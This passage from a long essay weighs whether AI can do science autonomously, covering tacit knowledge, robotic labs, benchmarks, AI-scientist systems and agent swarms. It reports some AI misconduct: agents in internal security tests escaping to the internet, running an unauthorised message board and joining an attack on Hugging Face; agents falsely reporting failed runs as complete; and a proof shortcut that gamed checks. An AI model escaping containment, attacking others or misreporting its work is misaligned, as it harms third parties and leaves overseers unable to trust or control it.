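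The reason something is missing from the record also matters. Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on through personal contact, most of which could be written down or otherwise recorded.

| Kind of knowledge | Why it is not in the paper | Example | Could someone record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The journal has no room, or the scientist keeps it back | The vacuum used in trial runs | Yes |
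| Mismatched salience | One side doesn't think to mention it and the other doesn't think to ask | The length of the thread | Yes, once someone asks |
| Ostensive | People can show it but can't describe it | How much grease is enough | Partly, by filming or measuring it |
| Unrecognised | The experimenter doesn't know that it matters | The transformer's effect on a laser | Yes, once someone notices |
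| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how | Speaking grammatically | Uncertain |

Only uncognisable knowledge would be a lasting barrier, and Collins found that it played no major part in the sapphire case. However, the physicists in Glasgow and Moscow already shared such knowledge, and a machine might not have it. In later work, which Taber (2013) reviews, Collins argued that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society as a whole and that machines cannot perform actions that depend on interpreting a social context.

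The success of language models now counts against a strict version of this view. They learned to write grammatically from huge amounts of text, which is the product of that skill, although nobody had given them a full set of rules. Laboratory work leaves less to learn from, because a published measurement contains little trace of the hand movements behind it.

### Adam and the A-Lab

Machines were doing experiments well before language models could plan them. Adam, a robot that Ross King and colleagues built at Aberystwyth University in Wales, investigated baker's yeast in the 2000s. Biologists knew that yeast had certain enzymes but not which genes carried the instructions for them. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to propose candidate genes, grew strains that lacked those genes, and measured how their growth changed. King's team reported in 2009 that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses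 and confirmed 12.

Adam needed a technician only to bring supplies and remove waste, but growing yeast in small wells was already a standard procedure, and people had built their practical skill into the equipment. The team also found that earlier papers already supported six of the hypotheses, which Adam had treated as open questions because its database was incomplete. The missing information had been published, so a language model might have supplied it.

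Gerbrand Ceder's group made larger claims for the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023 the group reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as new. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Another program identified the products from the patterns X-rays make when they scatter off a crystal.

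Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Many of the program's fits to the X-ray patterns were poor. The predictions had also assumed that each element occupied its own positions in the crystal, but in many of the products different elements probably shared positions, which would make them known materials. Ceder's group defended the laboratory's ability to make its targets but accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully. The robots had handled the powders well enough, and the main weakness was in identifying the products.

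### How well current models read and run experiments

In November 2026 OpenAI published BioBasicsBench, a test of how well AI agents interpret laboratory data. Its 100 tasks come from real experiments and use raw material such as instrument readings and photographs of bacterial colonies. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests often rely on images chosen for papers, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday results.

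GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's strongest model, earned 66.7% of the available points, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, according to 王. In one task, Astra told two patterns of DNA bands apart but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its count was about 12% too high. OpenAI warned that a higher score does not mean a model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory. Still, the 23-point gain between the two models suggests that AI can acquire much of this skill.

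An international group including Ceder released AISLE (AI Scientists' Last Exam) two days after BioBasicsBench. Unlike BioBasicsBench, it requires models to run experiments. The group connected seven models to two automated laboratories, where the models chose recipes, equipment carried them out, and sensors returned the results. The models ran 4,079 real experiments in all.

Most recipe-finding tasks allowed 12 attempts. When the models had to match a target colour by mixing four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard, and the corresponding task in Singapore had 15 successes. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs met the strict standard. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on finding recipes in simulation but 16.46 with real equipment.

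The researchers also secretly introduced a pipetting error partway through some runs. The models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Gemini, which had the best score for finding recipes, failed all three times. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed, but it kept mixing measurements from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi noticed the inconsistency but attributed it to noise. Checkhov might have recognised the problem sooner, but 12 attempts is very few compared with the sapphire work.

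Some of these failures look like a lack of tacit knowledge but may have a simpler cause. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them what to do next. The best agent met 40.8% of the criteria, and none met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The researchers then chose five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each. One hint was to judge a graph of DNA fragment sizes by its whole shape, because all five agents had looked only at the peak. With the hints, GPT-6 Astra got all five right.

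The hints contained no new biology. Astra had the knowledge it needed but overlooked what mattered, much as the Glasgow physicists did before Checkhov showed them the method. But people who already knew the answers wrote the hints, and finding the right hint may be most of the skill. The test was also small, and Gamow Labs, the company behind it, sells data of this kind.

Failures caused by bad advice can also be mistaken for a lack of hands-on skill. In a 2025 trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks, and those with AI models did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. Some commentators took this as proof that hands-on skill was the barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations and found that the models had often been wrong, including on steps that required no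 manual work. Models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes.

### Learning by practice

The Canadians who invented the TEA laser had nobody to teach them, so they learned by trial and error. A robot could do the same. Georgescu and Narayanamurti accept this, and write that robots will have to practise in the laboratory as doctoral students do.

The best evidence for learning by practice comes from work that a machine can repeat many times. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to look for cheaper ways to make protein without living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes and cut the cost of the protein by about 40% from the previous best, as 王 reports. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's changes made a procedure for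 copying DNA 79 times as efficient. These results fit the idea that AI does well where results can be checked quickly, even when the published record is incomplete. They also depended on people who had already built reliable equipment and procedures.

Some evidence suggests that records of failure help too. In 2016, chemists at Haverford College trained a program on nearly 4,000 reactions from their old notebooks, including many that had failed. When they tried to make new crystals, the program's suggestions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the chemists' own choices. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, is now collecting failed results from its own automated experiments to improve its models. Nobody has yet shown how much the failures add, which would require comparing a model trained with them to one trained without them.

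The case for recording manual skill is weaker. Sensors could measure the grease on a thread or the force of a clamp, but someone must first suspect that these matter. Films of experiments, like any instructional video, don't give viewers practice. In AISLE's handling test, models had to get equipment to measure out thick resins, and the success rate fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the resin became more viscous. Robots can do some delicate work, though. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* lists Qumus, an AI system that has made graphene and transistors from very thin layers of material.

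Practice also takes time, and how much depends on the experiment. A robot can test thousands of mixtures that react within hours, but it can't learn from 36,000 trials in a row if each one requires waiting months for an animal to age. In those experiments, a technician's memory of what failed last time is much harder to replace.

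## Tests of AI systems that run whole research projects

Besides running experiments, a research project involves choosing a problem, forming a hypothesis, interpreting the result, writing it up and getting it checked. Since 2024 several teams have built AI systems that they describe as automating most or all of these steps. In nearly every case, people still did some of the work.

### Papers on machine learning

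Machine learning is a convenient field for such systems because the experiments are computer programs. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released a system that wrote complete papers for about $15 each. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that people had to supply a broad research direction and working code to start from.

A later version, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), writes its own starting code. People name a subfield, and the system proposes ideas and discards any that look too similar to existing papers. It then writes a program for an experiment, runs it, and examines the graphs. If the program crashes or the graphs make no sense, it tries to repair the program. Otherwise it builds on the most promising attempts. It gets a prototype to work, tunes it, runs the main experiments, and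 then removes parts to see which ones mattered. It writes the paper from its notes, and an Automated Reviewer combines five AI-written reviews into a decision to accept or reject.

The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The team withdrew all three, as it had agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. The team judged that none of its papers was good enough for the main conference.

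Nobody edited the papers, but people picked the most promising outputs at each stage and checked that the code did what the papers claimed. Yamada and colleagues correctly note that the same papers would have existed among many others without this selection, but someone would then have had to find them.

The Automated Reviewer is not yet a good substitute for that person. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on papers that a conference accepted and papers that it rejected, is 69%. Human reviewers scored 66% in an experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. But the program is much more lenient, accepting 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. If a system wrote 100 papers and 10 were good enough to publish, at these rates the program would accept about 8 of the good papers and 40 of the weak ones, and human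 reviewers would accept about 5 and 15.

Newer systems write better papers, at least when people supply the measure of success. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reviews many of them. Google's ScientistTwo took problems, data and measures of success from 107 conference papers and reportedly improved on the published method in 86 cases. Nine human reviewers scored 33 of the resulting papers and judged them about as good as accepted papers written by people.

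Agents did worse on open problems. In a six-day study from 2026, an agent that used Claude Opus 4.8 got the same starting point as two human teams. It wrote two papers, but neither made real progress, and experts rejected both. Another study tested agents on 97 complete scientific workflows, and the best agent finished 20. In one widely used setup, 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the failure rates are probably out of date. Still, the false reports of success are a good reason to have someone else check an agent's work.

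Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) suggest in *pAI/MSc* that the two kinds of task differ because many recent successes came in narrow domains with quick tests and automatic scoring, while academic research often has none of these. Their system is meant to turn a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper with at most ten human interventions. People remain responsible for novelty, correctness and the decision to publish.

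### Hypotheses for people to test

In biology, AI can do the reading and much of the reasoning, but the experiments usually need a laboratory. Google's Co-Scientist mainly produces hypotheses. A scientist describes a goal, and several agents based on Google's Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and rewrite the better ones.

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked the AI system Co-Scientist which existing drugs might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top suggestions to test, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts chose three of the suggestions, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

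The result for KIRA6 is less impressive than its effect on one line of leukaemia cells suggests. KIRA6 halved that line's growth at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, whereas halving the growth of the non-leukaemia comparison cells took 180 nanomolar. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose that slowed their growth would have harmed the comparison cells more.

Co-Scientist also recommended three types of drug for liver fibrosis. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of them reduced signs of scarring in laboratory tests.

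Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, does more of the steps. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris. It then read about 400 more papers, suggested 30 drugs and ranked them. Researchers tested some of the drugs and uploaded the data, which Robin analysed before suggesting another round. The best drug in the second round was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

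In FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) say that people did the physical experiments but that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". The preprint shows a somewhat larger human role. Researchers replaced the material that Robin proposed for the cells to absorb with fluorescent beads, because beads were available. They also told Robin what type of analysis to run, and its analysis agent relied heavily on instructions from experts.

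People also got a different result from the same data. In the preprint, Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. *Put the Lab in the Loop* gives Robin's figure as 1.89 and the human figure as 1.75. Both analyses found that the drug had an effect, but the size of that effect matters to a biologist deciding whether to pursue it.

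Robin found a paper showing that a drug of the same class as ripasudil helped these cells clear debris, and connected this to the disease, much as Don Swanson had linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome. Robin's developers told The Scientist, for *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that this was not yet a "move-37" moment, referring to a move that the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in a 2016 match and that experts at first took for a mistake.

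People give Kosmos, a later system from Robin's developers, a data set and an objective. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in a twelve-hour run, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. Experts who checked statements from selected reports found that 85.5% of those about data analysis were accurate, but only 57.9% of those that combined findings into a broader conclusion. Interpretation was weaker than analysis, as it was for the agents that misread laboratory images.

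| Step | The AI Scientist | Co-Scientist | Robin | Kosmos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People set the theme, AI chose within it | People | People named the disease | People |
| Forming a hypothesis | AI | AI, with experts making the shortlist | AI | AI |
| Testing it | AI | People | People | AI, on data from people |
| Interpreting the result | AI | Mostly people | AI, with expert instructions | AI |
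| Writing it up | AI | Mostly people | Mostly people | AI |
| Checking it | AI and people | People | People | People |

Some experiments don't need a laboratory. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes a system in which a master agent directs other agents through whole studies, with people as the subjects.

### From a cell culture to a patient

Ripasudil must still go through most of the usual steps before it can become a treatment for macular degeneration. According to Nature Asia, treatments suggested by Robin would need further preclinical tests and clinical trials. Doctors already know a good deal about ripasudil's safety in the eye, which should help. But a trial needs ethical approval, hospitals to recruit and examine patients, and enough time to see whether their sight deteriorates more slowly. A regulator must then decide whether the benefits for this disease outweigh the risks.

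These steps are necessary because results from cells in a dish are a poor guide to how patients will respond. Binimetinib, one of Co-Scientist's successes, inhibited most of the leukaemia lines at about 2 nanomolar, but in an earlier trial it did little on its own for patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatments. Co-Scientist reasonably suggested trying it earlier in the disease, but only another trial could show whether that works.

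Rentosertib, a drug candidate from the company Insilico Medicine, has been through more of this process. Insilico's software picked out a protein called TNIK as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and helped design a molecule to block the protein. Chemists made the molecule, and other researchers tested it in animals and then in healthy volunteers. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, hospitals in China gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in those who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those who took the placebo.

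That was encouraging, but each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to assess safety. Showing that the drug works requires larger and longer trials. AI might shorten the search for a target from years to months without shortening the time it takes to see whether a patient's lungs get worse. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) similarly argues that systems like Robin could reshape early drug discovery only if policy provides the data, infrastructure, regulation and incentives they need.

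### Calculations and delegated tasks

AI does much better when people have already reduced a problem to a calculation. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems for *TheoPhysEval* from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. Each problem had a numerical answer that was hard to guess, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and programming tools but no hints, solved 49 for about $2.30 each.

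Astra had correctly solved several other problems that the researchers at first thought it had got wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. The one remaining failure was an unusual problem that required working backwards from a curve to an equation and depended partly on a play on words. Without the web, Astra still solved 46 problems, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature.

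Astra checked the experts' calculations better than the experts had, so AI did both the testing and part of the last step. But people had posed every problem. Most contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own papers, and the researchers had asked them to save important open questions for publication. Chandra and colleagues describe calculation as a late stage of research that comes after physicists have constructed a theory, asked an interesting question about it, and turned that question into something they can compute.

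They think this is why AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. In their experience, agents are not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first is too hard, and the problems agents suggest tend to be about uninteresting details. They acknowledge that these are impressions and that other physicists may disagree.

An agent that succeeds fairly often at single tasks may still rarely finish a whole project. Suppose a project needs five tasks in a row, and the agent has an independent 50% chance of success at each. It would finish the project unaided about 3% of the time. With an 80% chance at each task, it would finish about 33% of the time. Real agents would do better because they can notice some failures and try again, but a modest improvement on each task can still greatly increase the chance of finishing a project.

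OpenAI's researchers use agents to write code, run experiments and do more complex tasks, and the company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company's agents now do 3.1 days of work for each day a human researcher works, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, but people still set the priorities and evaluate the results.

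### The case against autonomous discovery

Perhaps people will go on choosing the problems and judging the results only until the models improve. In May 2026, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argued that larger models and better tools will not be enough. They accept that AI is already useful to scientists, and they exempt mathematics because its results are quick to check. Their claim concerns the natural sciences, and they make four arguments for it:

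1. **Problems.** AI needs numbers to optimise, so it draws research towards whatever is easy to measure. A program can design a battery material with any property a scientist specifies, but the scientist must decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is holding batteries back.
2. **Training data.** Published papers leave out tacit knowledge and most failures.
3. **Diversity.** Developers train models to give answers that people prefer, which pushes the models towards consensus. When the researchers asked 12 leading models for hypotheses, the answers were similar.
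4. **Tests and feedback.** Most scientific tests for AI score a single answer, and few systems revise their beliefs after a physical experiment.

The paper also argues that giving an agent critics and tools does not solve these problems, because a critic can only choose among ideas that the underlying model produces. In a study it cites, the model's measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding tools for only 1.5%. This is a good argument against relying on elaborate tools, but it also suggests that better models would help a great deal, which is the opposite of what the paper sets out to show.

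The argument about training data has the most support, although laboratory practice can supply some of what the papers leave out. The argument about diversity is weaker. Bisht and colleagues think a model would probably have dismissed the crystal pattern that Dan Shechtman saw in 1982, because the accepted theory ruled it out. But many of Shechtman's colleagues also dismissed it for years. Models learn from rewards as well as from people's preferences. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI and concludes that systems trained by trial and error can create knowledge that people did not have. This reply works only where there is a reliable reward, which much of natural science doesn't have yet.

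Gusev and Bernal Neira provide the best evidence against the argument about problems, because they let AI choose the problems. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents papers, computing tools and a scope, which was sometimes an entire field, but no scientific ideas. They also gave the agents a standing instruction to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth.

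The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and Lean verified some of the results. But they estimated that a full review would take them months, and they did not claim that everything was correct or new. Much of the work looked to them like the small advances that make up most of science.

This shows that agents can choose their own problems, at least in theoretical fields. It does not show that they choose important ones, which Chandra and colleagues doubted, and nobody had tested the proposed experiments. Bisht and colleagues are therefore right about most current laboratory science, but their evidence does not establish that the limits are inherent in how developers build these systems. They do not consider the limits permanent either, since they propose remedies such as training models against scientific simulations.

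### Knowing only what was known in 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI can make the largest kind of discovery. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). The system could not have memorised the theory, and physicists would recognise it immediately.

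Several earlier tests partly resemble this one. In the 1980s, the program BACON rediscovered physical laws from tables of data. People had prepared the tables, so BACON did not have to decide which quantities to measure.

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of its developers, who recalled that it rediscovered opening patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Professional players now study the program's patterns. But AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go and the result of every game, while a physicist in 1911 had no equivalent signal of whether a theory was correct.

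Researchers tested Co-Scientist by asking it how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. They had already worked out the answer but had not yet published it. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was the one they had confirmed, that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses. This is good evidence that the system can form a hypothesis it has not read, though the researchers had chosen a question they knew had an answer.

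Hassabis's test could have the same weakness, depending on the instructions. A prompt that asked for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity, and mentioned the oddities in Mercury's orbit, would give the system a problem that Einstein had to choose for himself. An instruction simply to make progress in physics, like Gusev and Bernal Neira's, would make the test much harder. The system might then produce thousands of theories, and it would have to pick out the right one without help from physicists who already know which it is.

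A failure would be hard to interpret. People had published far less by 1911 than current models learn from, so a model trained only on that text might fail because it had too little data, not because it lacked originality. After a success, researchers would need to check the training data carefully for later material, such as a modern introduction to an old book.

The system would also have one advantage over Einstein, because the geometry of curved spaces that general relativity needs was already in print by 1911. Einstein learned to use it from 1912 onwards with the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician.

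## Whether AI agents can be their own scientific community

An AI system that gets stuck could ask another for help, as Einstein asked Grossmann. A large population of agents might also explain their results to one another, and check, use and build on them, without people. If so, AI might not need journals, referees and users. Longino's conditions don't rule out a community made up only of agents, so whether agents can do all this is an empirical question.

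Agents can cooperate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal cybersecurity tests had reached the internet by exploiting a service and turned that service into an unauthorised message board. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board over six days, and that about 700 of them, without being told to, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a group can cooperate well on a mistaken idea, so a scientific community has to do more than coordinate.

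| What a community does | What AI agents have done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises results | Found faults in one another's proofs, code and drafts | A measured rate of the errors they miss |
| Explains them | Written papers, and helped with a guide to the Riemann proof | Evidence of what readers can do afterwards |
| Applies them | Proposed drugs and laboratory recipes, some of which worked in tests | Most of the hands-on work, and clinical trials |
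| Extends them | Built on published results in several theoretical fields | Evidence that the extensions matter |
| Spreads effort over problems | Chosen their own problems within a broad scope | Evidence that they choose well |
| Keeps a record | Logged failures and withdrawn claims within a project | A record that other projects use |
| Answers for mistakes | Nothing comparable | Someone whom others can hold responsible |

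### Agents that review one another

The swarms that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran come closest to a community, because criticism was part of the procedure. Every result had to pass a review by an agent with no memory of the work. Agents that used one developer's model also checked work done with the other developer's model. When the agents wrote a paper, five new reviewers read it at every stage, and the cycle repeated until they found no major problem. The swarms produced 45 potential papers, 22 of them complete drafts, and proposed eight programmes of experiments. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, although the first four weeks of use would have cost more than $15,000 at metered prices.

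The agents corrected at least one serious mistake without help. Their program calculates a lower bound for an optimisation problem, a value that no solution can go below, and issues a certificate that a second program can check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later agent audited the checker and found that it accepted some invalid steps. The agents repaired it and rechecked the old certificates, of which 188 passed. They then reran all the problems, certified bounds for 203, and withdrew the original claim. None of the bounds turned out to be false, although some of the original certificates were invalid.

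Nobody has independently reviewed the same material, so it is unclear how many mistakes the agents missed. In controlled trials, human referees found only a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in manuscripts, so the standard to match is not very high. But agents also approve bad work. In another swarm from 2026, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut hidden in a definition. In a separate study, people found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts that had passed automated review.

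In the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, one AI agent acted as the head of a laboratory, others as specialists, and one as a critic. A human researcher set the agenda and wrote about 1% of the words. The agents combined existing protein-design programs to modify four nanobodies (small antibody fragments) so that they would bind to newer variants of the coronavirus. People made and tested 92 designs, and two bound better to recent variants. However, the agents all ran on the same model, so the critic had the same knowledge and blind spots as the agents it criticised.

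Zou also helped to organise Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 where every paper had an AI system as its first author. Language models reviewed the submissions, human experts assessed those with the best scores, and the conference accepted 48. An event like this can show whether AI reviewers can sort papers, but not whether AI authors change their minds when critics are right, because the process ends with a decision rather than further research.

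### Why variety matters

A community of copies would have trouble even if each copy were an excellent scientist. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so each chemist sensibly chooses them. But only model building could have solved the problem, so the chemists "are still working on the problem."

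Suppose that method A is the right one with probability 0.7 and method B with probability 0.3. If *n* workers use the right method, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^*n*, because each has an independent 50% chance. Workers on the wrong method always fail. With ten workers, *n* of them on A, the chance that the community succeeds is

0.7 × (1 − 0.5^*n*) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^(10 − *n*))

| Workers on A | Workers on B | Chance of success |
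|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 69.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 84.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 92.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 95.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |

Ten identical agents that each pick the better method, A, will together succeed about 70% of the time. The tenth agent on A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to that rate, while the first agent on B would add 15 points.

Kitcher pointed out that selfish scientists can do better than high-minded ones. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. If all ten workers use method A, each has a 7% chance of the prize, while one who moves to method B has a 15% chance. Workers stop moving when seven are on A and three on B, because nobody can then gain by switching. The community's chance of solving the problem is then within about a percentage point of the best possible.

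AI agents don't need a prize, because an operator can assign three of them to B. Even agents that chose at random, each with a 70% chance of picking A, would succeed about 93% of the time. The example depends more on the assumptions that somebody has thought of method B and that the workers succeed or fail independently. If agents on the same method always succeeded or failed together, putting all ten on A would give a 35% chance of success, and any split would give 50%, however many agents there were.

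### How much agents should share

Sharing results can also reduce variety. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes four medical researchers comparing an established treatment with a new one that is in fact better. At first they put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each works on the treatment they favour. The two who try the new treatment each get a mildly discouraging result, one that is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better.

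If all four hear about both results, their estimates fall to about 18, 30, 32 and 46%. They all go back to the old treatment, so they learn nothing more about the new one and never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56% and she would have tried the new treatment again. In Zollman's computer simulations, groups whose members saw everyone's results settled on a treatment sooner than groups whose members saw only two neighbours' results, but they more often settled on the worse one.

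Later work showed that this effect is fragile. Zollman had assumed that the treatments worked 50% and 50.1% of the time, which are very hard to tell apart. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tried other values with ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round. The advantage of sharing less was under two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the group that shared everything was right in 99.12% of simulations and took an average of 20 rounds, while the group that shared only with neighbours was always right but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

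Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sharing less helps only when learning is difficult, and that there are better remedies even then, such as having some stubborn researchers or demanding more data before anyone gives up. The value of *transient diversity*, or pursuing several ideas for a while before agreeing on one, held up across the models they examined. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) similarly found that a mixture of mavericks, who avoid approaches that others have tried, and followers, who copy those approaches, is ideal in many fields. Zollman now says in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) that there is no unequivocal answer to whether more connections are good or bad.

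The results for large groups don't establish that a swarm should share everything, because each simulated researcher collects new data, whereas a thousand agents that read the same papers have only one body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding agents won't help. There is little direct evidence about how AI groups should communicate. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that diversity helps groups of AI agents up to a point and then destabilises them, and that many of their messages are redundant. According to *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), nobody had previously put groups of language-model agents on networks of different shapes and had them search a space step by step.

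### How alike the models are

An operator can increase variety by using models from several developers, as Gusev and Bernal Neira did. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps by giving 15 models true and false claims to judge. They measured *false agreement*, in which two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

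*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. In one of the study's comparisons, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family, which would raise the figure to 9.8%, and 0.26 for models from different families, which would raise it to 8.2%. Halving both models' error rates would help much more than using models from different families, reducing the figure to 4.2% even with a correlation of 0.36.

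The measured benefit of mixing families was also small. Gorbett and colleagues used small classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. So an accurate checker is usually more useful than one from a different family. The study used models that anyone can download. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong.

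Adding more AI checkers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The number of effective votes is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel's φ was 0.391, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent judges.

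*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, describes another limit. If every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. This happened in open-ended mathematics and coding, much more often than comparing the models in pairs suggested. The limit applies to choosing among existing answers, but agents can learn something none of them knew by running a new experiment or trying to write a formal proof.

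Agreement among models is not always a bad sign. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 test questions that all 37 of its models had apparently got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same answer, but sometimes the models agreed because the test was flawed. More recently, some of GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations exposed errors in the experts' solutions.

The models' ideas, like their errors, may be similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended prompt from each of 25 models. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied that the baseline was too low, because it came from answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers to the same prompt will have something in common. They still found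 some extra similarity with a fairer comparison, but they also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. An operator may therefore be able to get a swarm to consider method B by asking for it.

### Two proposals that keep people involved

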